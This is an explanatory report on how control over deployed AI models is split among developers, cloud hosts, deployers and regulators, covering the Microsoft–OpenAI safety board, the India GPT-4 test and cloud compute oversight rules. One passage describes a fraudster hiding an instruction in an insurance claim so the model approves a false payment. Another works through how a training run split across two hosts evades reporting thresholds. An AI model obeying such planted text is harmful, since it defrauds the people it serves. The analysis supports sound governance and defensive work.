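# Who controls a deployed AI model when developers, cloud providers and governments share authority over it

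## The parties that control a deployed AI model and the powers each holds

A deployed AI model is a trained model that people outside the team that built it can use, usually through an app or a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that computers in a data centre must load before it can answer anything. Few organisations do all of this alone. Often one company trains the model, another owns the data centre, a third builds a product on top, and a fourth buys that product for its staff. Outside testers look for dangers, and governments can forbid parts of the arrangement. Who controls the model depends on whether control means the power to alter it, stop it, monitor it, or make someone else do one of these things.

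### One request, from a desk to a model and back

Take an invented but ordinary case. A clerk at an insurance company asks a claims program to summarise a file. The insurer is the deployer, since it uses an AI system in its own work. The program comes from a small software firm, the downstream provider, which has no model of its own and builds on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic is the developer: it trained the model and decides on its releases. The software firm buys access through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers many companies' models, and AWS is therefore the host. (Statutes draw these lines in their own way; the European Union's AI Act has separate legal definitions of "provider" and "deployer".)

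When the clerk submits her question, the claims program adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that she never sees. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation along the chain can add such a prompt, often without the others knowing. The request then goes to AWS, which checks the software firm's credentials and data settings. To use Fable 5, the firm must let AWS keep prompts and answers for possible human review. If the firm's settings forbid that, the request fails with an error message, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

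If the settings pass, AWS runs the model without involving Anthropic. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS makes a full copy of the developer's software in accounts that its own staff own and operate, and that the developer has no access to those accounts, their logs or customers' prompts. Anthropic can't see the model's answer either. The model still carries the safeguards that Anthropic built for it. At the launch, AWS told customers that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer in place of Fable 5 when a prompt looked harmful in fields such as cybersecurity or biology. The answer travels back through the software firm's program to the clerk. AWS keeps the exchange for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it, and its staff may read whatever a classifier has flagged, under the rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

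Several parties don't handle the request. Evaluators, who may be contractors, research groups or public institutes, test the model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Regulators can give orders to any of the companies in their jurisdiction. An affected party may be a business that uses none of these products, such as a repair garage that the claims program wrongly marks as fraudulent. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), similarly includes evaluators, testers, vendors and buyers in the chain alongside developers and deployers.

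### Law, contract and the switch

Legal authority is the power to command or forbid under law. For example, the law makes banks directly liable when the AI they use fails or discriminates, whoever built it. Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that banks therefore press developers for specific contract terms. The law thus affects developers indirectly, through their contracts with banks.

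Contractual authority is the power to command or forbid under an agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Claude for Belo, a company with about 60 employees who relied on it, citing only a breach of its usage policy. Access returned after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Anthropic needed no court order because its commercial terms, as archived by ConductAtlas in May 2026, let it suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules.

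Technical control is the practical ability to run, change or switch off a model, regardless of what the law or a contract provides. For example, an administrator at a company that uses Bedrock can write a rule barring every team from agreeing to human review. Because Fable 5 requires that agreement, the rule makes it unavailable even to a team that has signed a contract and paid its bill.

Different parties can hold these powers because the powers come from different sources. A law binds those within its wording and territory, a contract binds those who agreed to it, and technical control belongs to whoever holds the weights and the machines, which could include a thief. On Bedrock, for example, AWS warns that a customer accepts the developer's licence by running the model for the first time. The insurer's software firm therefore owes duties to Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot monitor whether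 the firm meets them. AWS can, within limits, and it may suspend a customer who breaks AWS's terms or the developer's. If Belo had bought Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic could have objected to its conduct but would have needed AWS to close the account.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and the related, less restricted Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive. The government had the legal authority and Anthropic had the standing to ask, but AWS controlled access on Bedrock.

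### Who can do what

For a model that a host runs for its own customers, the powers fall roughly as follows.

| Party | Change the model | Switch it off | See how it is used | Order another party to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, by training a new version, which the host must then install | Only by asking the host | Little or nothing of prompts and answers | By contract: the host and its customers |
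| Host | Can add filters around it; holds the copy | Yes, for one customer or for all | Yes, within its own limits on storage and review | By contract: its customers |
| Downstream provider | Adds instructions; may fine-tune where the host offers it | In its own product | Its own product's traffic | By contract: its deployers |
| Deployer | No, apart from settings | For its own staff and users | Its own use | By contract, if it has bargaining power |
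| Evaluator | No | No | Only its own tests | Seldom; it can advise |
| Regulator | Not directly | By order | What others report or it demands | Yes, by law, within its territory |
| Affected party | No | No | Only the harm | Through a court or a complaint |

A host that holds a full copy of the weights could in principle alter them, though its agreement with the developer presumably prevents this. The developer does not run the machines, but it can still exercise some control by attaching conditions before it hands over the copy.

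Fable 5's data rules are an example of such a condition. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic and human review, and customers had to let the data leave AWS's systems. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, objected that this destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral intermediary between companies and model makers. AWS now does the review itself and passes nothing to Anthropic, but Anthropic still requires the review as a condition of access and decides which customers qualify for an exemption from retention.

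The division of powers changes when the developer serves the model itself, as Anthropic does through its own interface. *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a product that Anthropic also operates, although AWS checks identities and bills customers. Anthropic runs the system and processes the prompts and answers, so it can cut off a customer without anyone else's approval. The host has blunter powers, such as refusing log-ins or, where the model runs on its machines, withdrawing those machines.

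Microsoft's model catalogue, Foundry, includes both arrangements, so a buyer who knows only that a model comes through Microsoft cannot tell whose staff may read a flagged prompt. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Azure. OpenAI has no access to the prompts or answers there, and Microsoft employees read what the company's abuse monitoring flags. Anthropic runs Claude, and Microsoft names Anthropic as both the data processor and the party that guarantees the level of service. Even the option labelled "Hosted on Azure" is an Anthropic service running on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic reviews anything its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

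When a model's weights are public, many of these powers disappear. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it, and the developer cannot recall those copies or see what they do. The developer may still have contractual authority through a licence, but over people it cannot identify. A regulator can act against a company inside its territory, but no single order can shut down every copy. Norhashim notes that open-source projects spread responsibility over many contributors, some of them possibly rogue, while regulation tends to target large gatekeepers. Open-source licences also commonly limit the developer's liability. One benefit of public weights is that outsiders can examine the model for themselves, so the developer is no longer the only party with detailed knowledge of its flaws.

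A host can also offer a model whose weights are public, but it then controls only its own copy. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss family, whose weights OpenAI has published. A customer who disliked a host's retention rule could run those weights elsewhere.

### Who sees what first

Information about a deployed model is divided among the parties, as power is. The developer is the first to see training results and early test failures. The host sees compute use, such as a customer suddenly renting ten times the usual amount, and also holds the usage logs if it runs the model. The downstream provider receives complaints about its product, and the deployer sees wrong decisions. Outsiders see the harm done to them, but may not know that an AI system played a part in it.

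Some facts become visible only when someone combines these pieces of information. AWS's launch notice for Fable 5 justified data retention on the grounds that some patterns of misuse can be seen only across many exchanges. The same reasoning applies across companies, since an attacker who splits the work between two hosts leaves each with only part of the pattern. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic received figures on the volume of their use but none of the content. Such figures can reveal a sudden surge in use but not its purpose.

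NTIA therefore wants developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to report back how they have modified it and what it has done. In practice, each party knows little about companies it has no contract with. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) call this limit the "accountability horizon", a term that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also uses. The insurer in the example knows its software firm, may know that AWS is involved, and has probably never communicated with Anthropic.

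*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to pass down the chain. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may be unaware of a risk it has created. The risk may also arise only when two companies' components work together, so that nobody could have found it by examining either one alone. Only in the first case does a party know of the risk and withhold it, which matters when people later ask why nobody gave a warning.

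### Ignorance, delay and concealment

Suppose that a certain phrasing makes the claims program reveal other customers' files. The fault comes from the software firm's instructions in combination with the model, and no one has tested the two together, so the firm is ignorant of it. If one of the firm's engineers then reproduces the fault, and the firm tells the insurer three weeks later, once it has a repair, the firm has delayed disclosure. It would be concealing the fault if it instead told the insurer that a routine update had caused some odd results, and deleted the logs.

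The insurer can't tell these apart at first, because in every case it hears nothing. Distinguishing them requires dated evidence of what information the firm held and when, such as logs, test records and internal messages. It also requires deciding whose knowledge counts. An engineer may have understood the fault two weeks before the chief executive did, and a firm that can use its managers' ignorance as an excuse has a reason to keep them uninformed.

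A host can have legitimate reasons for not knowing how a model was used. Microsoft lets approved customers on Foundry turn off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring and the human review that goes with it, though automated checks may continue. A hospital or a law firm has good reason to want this, but after an incident the host may have no record from which to reconstruct what happened. Judging a party's claim that it did not know therefore also involves asking whether it could have known with reasonable effort, and who chose to keep it from knowing.

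Delay can be defensible too. A developer that announces a jailbreak before it has a fix gives everyone the method, and early reports may turn out to be false. A better test is whether the party meanwhile told those who could limit the damage, even if it told no one else. A party conceals a fact when it knows the fact, knows that others need it, and acts to keep them from learning it. A developer that openly declines to disclose its training methods is withholding information, but its customers know this and can bargain, run their own tests or go elsewhere. The remedies also differ, because a reporting deadline does nothing about a fault that nobody has noticed, and better monitoring does little when a company has decided to keep quiet.

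When a deployed model causes harm, or a party cuts it off, the same questions apply whatever the technology involved:

- Who could stop the system, and who could order that party to do it?
- Who knew first?
- Whom did they tell, and when?
- Who answered for the result, whether by paying, repairing the damage, losing a contract or facing a court?

The parties' interests conflict most plainly on the last question, liability. Norhashim observes that developers want to avoid liability for what deployers do, and deployers want to avoid it for whatever they cannot control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the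 harm. Both arguments concern how liability should be assigned, but contracts can assign it differently, within limits set by statutes on unfair terms. A small deployer with a take-it-or-leave-it agreement may therefore be liable for a model that it cannot change or inspect, and can switch off only within its own organization.

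## The Microsoft–OpenAI safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models and ChatGPT, set up a procedure for deciding whether a new model was ready for release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It also owned the data centres in which OpenAI developed its models, hosted those models for other companies, and built its own products on them, including a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. OpenAI answered to the directors of a nonprofit, who could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but had no authority over Microsoft.

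Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed deployments through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

### The board's remit and powers

The main public description of the board is in Microsoft's (2023) statement on its safety policies for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a set of capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed the board's review before its first release or "downstream deployment", a phrase that seems to cover Microsoft products such as Bing. Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were.

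For each joint review, staff of the two companies prepared documents showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The evidence could include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and tests by outside evaluators "as appropriate". The review also covered what Microsoft called capability discovery, which meant finding out what the model could do. Microsoft alone then reviewed the finished product, because a product can have filters and limits that the bare model lacks. A version of Bing built on GPT-4 therefore had to pass both reviews.

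Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process. In its description of the board, however, Microsoft did not name the members or explain how many seats each company had, how the board made decisions, or what happened when the companies disagreed.

The safety board's power to refuse a release has to be inferred from particular episodes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says the board approved one of three proposed enhancements to GPT-4. This suggests that the board could rule on individual features and withhold approval from some. It doesn't show whether a refusal was contractually binding or was a recommendation that both companies normally followed.

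The board may have had contractual authority, but even a binding refusal would have been hard to enforce against Microsoft. Microsoft ran Bing and owned the machines, so once it had a copy of the model, it could send users' queries to that copy without any action by OpenAI.

### What happened in India

Much of what is known about the test comes from an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew on internal documents and conversations with more than a hundred people, including Altman, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

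*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), published by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarises a report that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without telling users. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. GPT-4 did not become publicly available until March 2023.

According to a New Yorker article quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors but had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the reporters that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

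The New Yorker describes the model as an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Madhyamam and Hagey's account both call it GPT-4. The difference may only be loose wording, since ChatGPT is a product that has run on several models. A more important discrepancy concerns what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reported both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not hear of the test at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if Microsoft heard the objection and then proceeded without announcing it. Altman may have left the test out of the briefing because he didn't know about it, but if he did know, he withheld a fact that the directors needed to oversee him. The New Yorker says he "neglected" to mention it, which implies that he knew, but it doesn't say when he was told.

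Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, though it may have come earlier. The confirmation settles that GPT-4 was used, because Microsoft had every reason to keep denying it if it could. It also means that Microsoft's first public account was false. Shaw may have known this, or he may have repeated what a product team told him, since a large company's spokesman often has no direct knowledge of what engineers ran in one country.

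Microsoft could have disclosed the test in its 2023 statement. The statement describes in some detail how the company prepared Bing's chatbot, with rounds of adversarial testing before a "limited release preview" and a gradual launch afterwards, but that passage does not mention India. Everything in it may be true, since the board did review GPT-4 at some point. A reader in the UK government would still have believed that the review came before any public use.

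### What Altman said about later approvals

Press accounts often treat two separate complaints about Altman as one. The first is that he failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had run the GPT-4 test in India without approval. The second is that he made false statements about whether models or features had approval, or needed it.

The earliest example dates from the winter of 2022, when Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. A journalist reconstructed these events from insiders' accounts. The joint board's records, if it kept any, would show which features it approved and when.

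A second example comes from the sworn, recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Musk v. Altman, the case that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought over the organization's turn from charity to business. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported her testimony that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. He said this to her as an executive, not to the directors. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quoted her wider complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.

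The model in her story was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the hearing, described this as a claim Molo still had to prove. Molo's claim is weaker evidence than Murati's testimony, and the judge reminded the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

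The former directors' testimony concerned their trust in Altman more broadly. In the parts of her deposition that Piedmont Exedra reported, McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and real doubts about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. Molo told Altman that Toner, McCauley and others had accused him of lying about OpenAI's safety processes. Altman disputed some of the wording, and testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. His answer addressed the breakdown of trust as a whole and doesn't explain why his briefings didn't mention the test in India.

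On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had misled anyone about safety reviews. Musk had also accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged wrongdoing, but Microsoft could not be liable once the claims against OpenAI failed.

### A small breach or a bad precedent

The Indian test could be seen as a minor breach. The model was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released publicly a few months later, and neither Madhyamam's report nor the passage in The New Yorker describes a user who came to harm. Microsoft also had a respectable argument for trying products on the public early, because users do things that testers don't think of. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023 that a company cannot perfect a product in a laboratory and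 has to test it with people, according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Trying a new model on some of a search engine's users and watching the results is ordinary industry practice.

This defence relies on hindsight. The board's review was partly meant to establish what a model could do, and Microsoft ran the test before the review was finished. Microsoft may have had good informal grounds for thinking the model safe, but OpenAI, which knew the model best, had advised against the test. The people exposed to any risk did not know they were taking part.

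At the trial, David Schizer made a version of the opposing argument about GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misstating whether one was required, even if the model later proved safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. His opinion depended on facts that Molo had asked him to assume. Part of his reasoning still applies to the India test. Nobody knows beforehand which model will turn out to be dangerous, so a procedure that applies only to dangerous models can't protect anyone.

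It is harder to establish whether the Indian test made later breaches more likely. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing an unreleased GPT-4 into Bing's chatbot, and that Microsoft had gone ahead. That dispute was about Bing's wider launch, not India, but it suggests that Microsoft did not treat OpenAI's objections as binding. If the claims about GPT-4 Turbo are true, OpenAI's own chief executive treated the review as optional a year later. No public evidence shows that anyone in these later episodes based their decisions on what had happened in India.

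thezvi argues that the test had lasting effects of a different kind. "Sydney" was the name of an early chatbot persona in Bing, and he believes that the release placed the idea of Sydney permanently in the text from which later models learn. He gives no evidence that would separate the Indian test from the far larger publicity that Sydney attracted when Bing's chatbot launched in 2023, so the Indian test can hardly bear much of the blame.

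The India test is a stronger precedent for the consequences of bypassing a review. Microsoft ran the test, and no account describes a penalty for it. The test did harm relations inside OpenAI. Hagey's account lists Altman's silence about India among the reasons the directors came to distrust him, along with the three enhancements and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund. They dismissed him in November 2023, but he was back within days, and McCauley and other directors left. The directors could punish Altman, if only briefly, for not telling them about the test, but they could do nothing to Microsoft for bypassing the review. Neither company then faced the kind of reporting duty that some American states later imposed on developers.

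### Who decides under the later agreements

Microsoft's contracts had given it some power over OpenAI's safety commitments from the start. OpenAI's charter promised that if another developer came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, OpenAI would stop competing with that developer and help it, a commitment known as "merge and assist". OpenAI defines AGI, roughly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, made that promise his first safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal was closing, he found that it gave Microsoft a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew. Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud, according to a New Yorker account quoted by thezvi. Altman told the magazine he did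 not remember this.

The most direct recent statement about releases is in Altman's testimony. Microsoft's lawyer asked him what rights Microsoft would have to AGI if OpenAI chose not to commercialise it. Altman answered that Microsoft may commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI held something back for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either. By his account, OpenAI can now contractually stop Microsoft from selling a model. His answer leaves open whether a trial on some of Bing's users before any public release, as happened in India, would count as commercialising.

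The companies also had to agree on who decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, because money depends on the answer. OpenAI's own board used to make that decision. Schizer testified that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring expanded Microsoft's claim to future revenue if OpenAI achieves AGI. Under the terms the two companies announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and OpenAI's interface for other software developers would stay on Microsoft's cloud until that point. OpenAI's models have since become available on Amazon Bedrock, so the companies have evidently changed at least some of those terms, and it is unclear whether the panel still has a role. In any case, the panel would decide whether a system meets the definition of AGI, and a model could fall well short of that definition and still be too dangerous to release.

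It is also unclear what became of the Deployment Safety Board. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. KTVU's account of his testimony covers several internal teams but no joint body with Microsoft. This is weak evidence that the Deployment Safety Board no longer exists, because Kolter was rebutting the charge that OpenAI puts profit before safety and had no particular reason to discuss Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

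If the joint board still exists, it covers less than it did in 2022. Microsoft was then the cloud company through which OpenAI's models reached other businesses, so a review that bound both companies would have bound nearly everyone who could release GPT-4 to the public. Amazon now hosts OpenAI's models too, and a refusal by the board could bind Amazon only as far as Amazon's contract with OpenAI allows.

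## Cloud providers as a checkpoint between developers and regulators

A government that wants every host to follow the same safety rule can regulate the hosts directly instead of relying on their contracts with developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, few companies can supply that many, and each typically serves several developers. A regulator could therefore oversee many developers through a few hosts, much as financial regulators rely on banks to check their customers.

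Under the proposal, hosts would do four things:

- secure the machines, so that nobody steals the weights or the training data;
- keep records of who rented how much computing power, which investigators could use after an incident;
- verify who their customers are and whether their use of the machines matches what they have declared;
- enforce the rules by limiting or cutting off a customer's access.

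A cloud provider could refuse to supply the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Providers already have the technical means to do this because they can close any customer's account. They had no legal duty to do so in 2024, when, as Heim and colleagues noted, no American law expressly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

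### What a host can observe

How much a cloud provider sees depends on the service it sells. On Bedrock, AWS runs finished models for its customers and handles their prompts and the models' answers. When a developer rents machines and loads its own software onto them, the provider sees much less. Heim and colleagues focus on rented machines and exclude ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider.

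A cloud provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer uses, of what type, and for how many hours. It can also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines, and some providers record how heavily each chip is used. From this data, a provider can infer a good deal about the kind of work the customer is doing. For example, a large training run in 2024 would probably have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the internet. Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often collect such data already to improve their services.

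Without reading a customer's code or data, a cloud provider normally cannot tell which model is running, what data the customer is training it on, or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip, may eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote.

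Even recognising the type of work is error-prone. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT to tell ten model designs apart, and they reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to commercial data centres, where software and hardware vary more. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high if a customer's name goes to a regulator after each false alarm. A customer can also disguise a training run, for example by leaving chips partly idle, though wasting capacity at this scale could be very expensive.

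### A training run split between two hosts

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) for training a model. A developer that rented 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could perform 8 × 10^18 per second in total and would reach the threshold in about 145 days. Heim and colleagues estimate that it would take 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, which implies a little over half the useful speed per chip assumed above.

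A single host could estimate the number of operations from its billing records and an assumption about how busy the chips were. If the developer instead trains the same model on 10,000 chips rented from each of two hosts for the same 145 days, each host counts only 5 × 10^25 operations, and neither can tell from its own records that the total crosses the threshold.

Running both halves at once is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and large training runs have generally needed them in one place. Hosts also meter the data that leaves their machines, so heavy traffic to a competitor's data centre might reveal the arrangement. The developer could more easily run the halves one after the other, renting all 20,000 chips from one host for about 72 days, then copying the half-trained model to another host and finishing there. Each host would again count 5 × 10^25 operations,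 but would also see the chips working fast enough to reach 10^26 in 145 days. Heim and colleagues therefore want hosts to measure the rate as well as the total. A trigger set at that rate would still miss a simultaneous split, because each host would see only half the rate.

Hosts could catch both versions by pooling their records, although antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging customer data. Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting soon becomes impractical. Each new generation of models has needed roughly ten times the computing power of the last, so a developer evading a threshold set just above existing models would need more than ten hosts. This argument works well for a run of 10^27 operations, but the run in this example only just reaches the threshold and needs only two hosts.

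### Why serving a model is harder to monitor

Once a training run ends, the total computing power it used is a rough guide to what the model can do. The total used to serve the model keeps growing for as long as people use it, and reflects how many users it has and how fast it answers. A homework helper with millions of users may need far more chips than a more capable model that a small group uses to plan break-ins.

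Serving a model is also easier to spread across several hosts than training one, because separate copies can answer separate users without exchanging data, so the developer loses little efficiency. Heim and colleagues think hosts could probably still recognise large-scale serving from its use of chips, power and networks, but they concede that a host can't identify the model without looking at the customer's code or data. If a regulator banned one model, a host without that access could close a suspected customer's whole account, but it couldn't find and stop that model among the customer's other work.

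Counting chips is a better way to monitor a model's training than its use. A host that runs the model as a service, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock, can check users' prompts and the model's replies, but this intrudes more on privacy. A developer that wants to avoid those checks can rent machines and run the model on them itself.

### Customer checks in American law

The American effort to make cloud companies identify their customers began as a measure against hackers. An executive order of 19 January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose rules making companies that rent out computing infrastructure check their customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. On 29 January 2024, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft rule to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional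 Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American hosts and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report certain large training runs.

The reporting duty applied to models with "potential capabilities" that could help in malicious cyber activity. Hosts could not easily tell which models had these capabilities, because a model's electricity use does not show what it can do. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, advised the bureau to proceed only with identity checks for now.

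The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was one of the rule's two legal bases.

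Export controls offered another route. They already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). A similar bill had passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate, and the new one had not become law by November 2026.

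The bureau then acted without the statute, announcing an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later, while the public could still comment. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

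This limit is far lower than the one in Biden's order. At the speed assumed in the example above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit also applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time, so a customer could not avoid it by moving a half-finished training run to another host. Data centres that share workloads count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

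The new rule requires a supplier to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. The rule can also apply when a permitted customer uses rented chips to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that suppliers and data centres may therefore need to know about their customers' customers. Existing contracts may not entitle them to that information, and they can't get it by measuring chips and power.

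A court could still narrow the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power, and WilmerHale questions in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) whether existing law authorises everything the bureau has done. Even if the rule is upheld, it covers only a small part of what Heim and colleagues proposed. It is meant to keep computing power from certain countries and does not require anyone to check whether a model is safe. It does not apply to an American developer that trains and serves a dangerous model for American users in an American data centre.

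### Where shared responsibility breaks down

Hosts already do much of the security work that Heim and colleagues would give them. Under the cloud industry's shared responsibility model, the host protects the buildings, hardware and network, and the customer protects what it puts on them, including its data, passwords and access rules. Heim and colleagues judge that this arrangement stops most opportunistic attackers when both sides do their part, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

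A developer and a cloud host can divide the security work without settling who must disclose a flaw. A company that finds a flaw in software its customers have installed usually has to tell them, because they need to install the repair. A host can often repair its own machines without its customers' help, and they may never learn that the flaw existed. A developer whose weights were on those machines would still want to know, because the weights could have been stolen before the repair. Unless a law or contract requires notice, the host decides whether to give it.

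Extending the shared responsibility model to AI means deciding who is responsible for additional layers, such as the weights, the safeguards, the downstream provider's instructions and the deployer's use of the product. This works when a fault lies in one layer. If someone steals the weights from the host's machines, or a deployer gives every employee access to confidential files, it is fairly clear who should have prevented it.

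A fault in a model's behaviour can be much harder to attribute to one party. Suppose a fraudster hides a sentence in an insurance claim telling the AI system to approve the payment. The model approves it, and the insurer pays a false claim. The host's machines worked correctly, and nobody broke into them. The developer trained the model to follow instructions, as its customers wanted. The software firm's product passed the document to the model as designed, and the insurer's clerk had permission to open it. Each party can show that its own part worked as intended.

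A court could divide the loss as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes, but that would not settle who should have tested the complete system beforehand. The software firm is the natural candidate because it assembles the system. It can test it as a whole and add checks, such as human approval for payments, but it cannot retrain the model.

### Privacy, evasion and conflicts of interest

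CDT, a digital rights group, objected strongly to the 2024 proposal on privacy grounds. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* pointed out that a host can identify its foreign customers only by asking American customers to prove they are American. The host would also have to store foreign customers' payment details and internet addresses for long periods. CDT also argued that the reporting duty would force hosts to hand over customer information that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbids them to disclose without a subpoena or other legal process.

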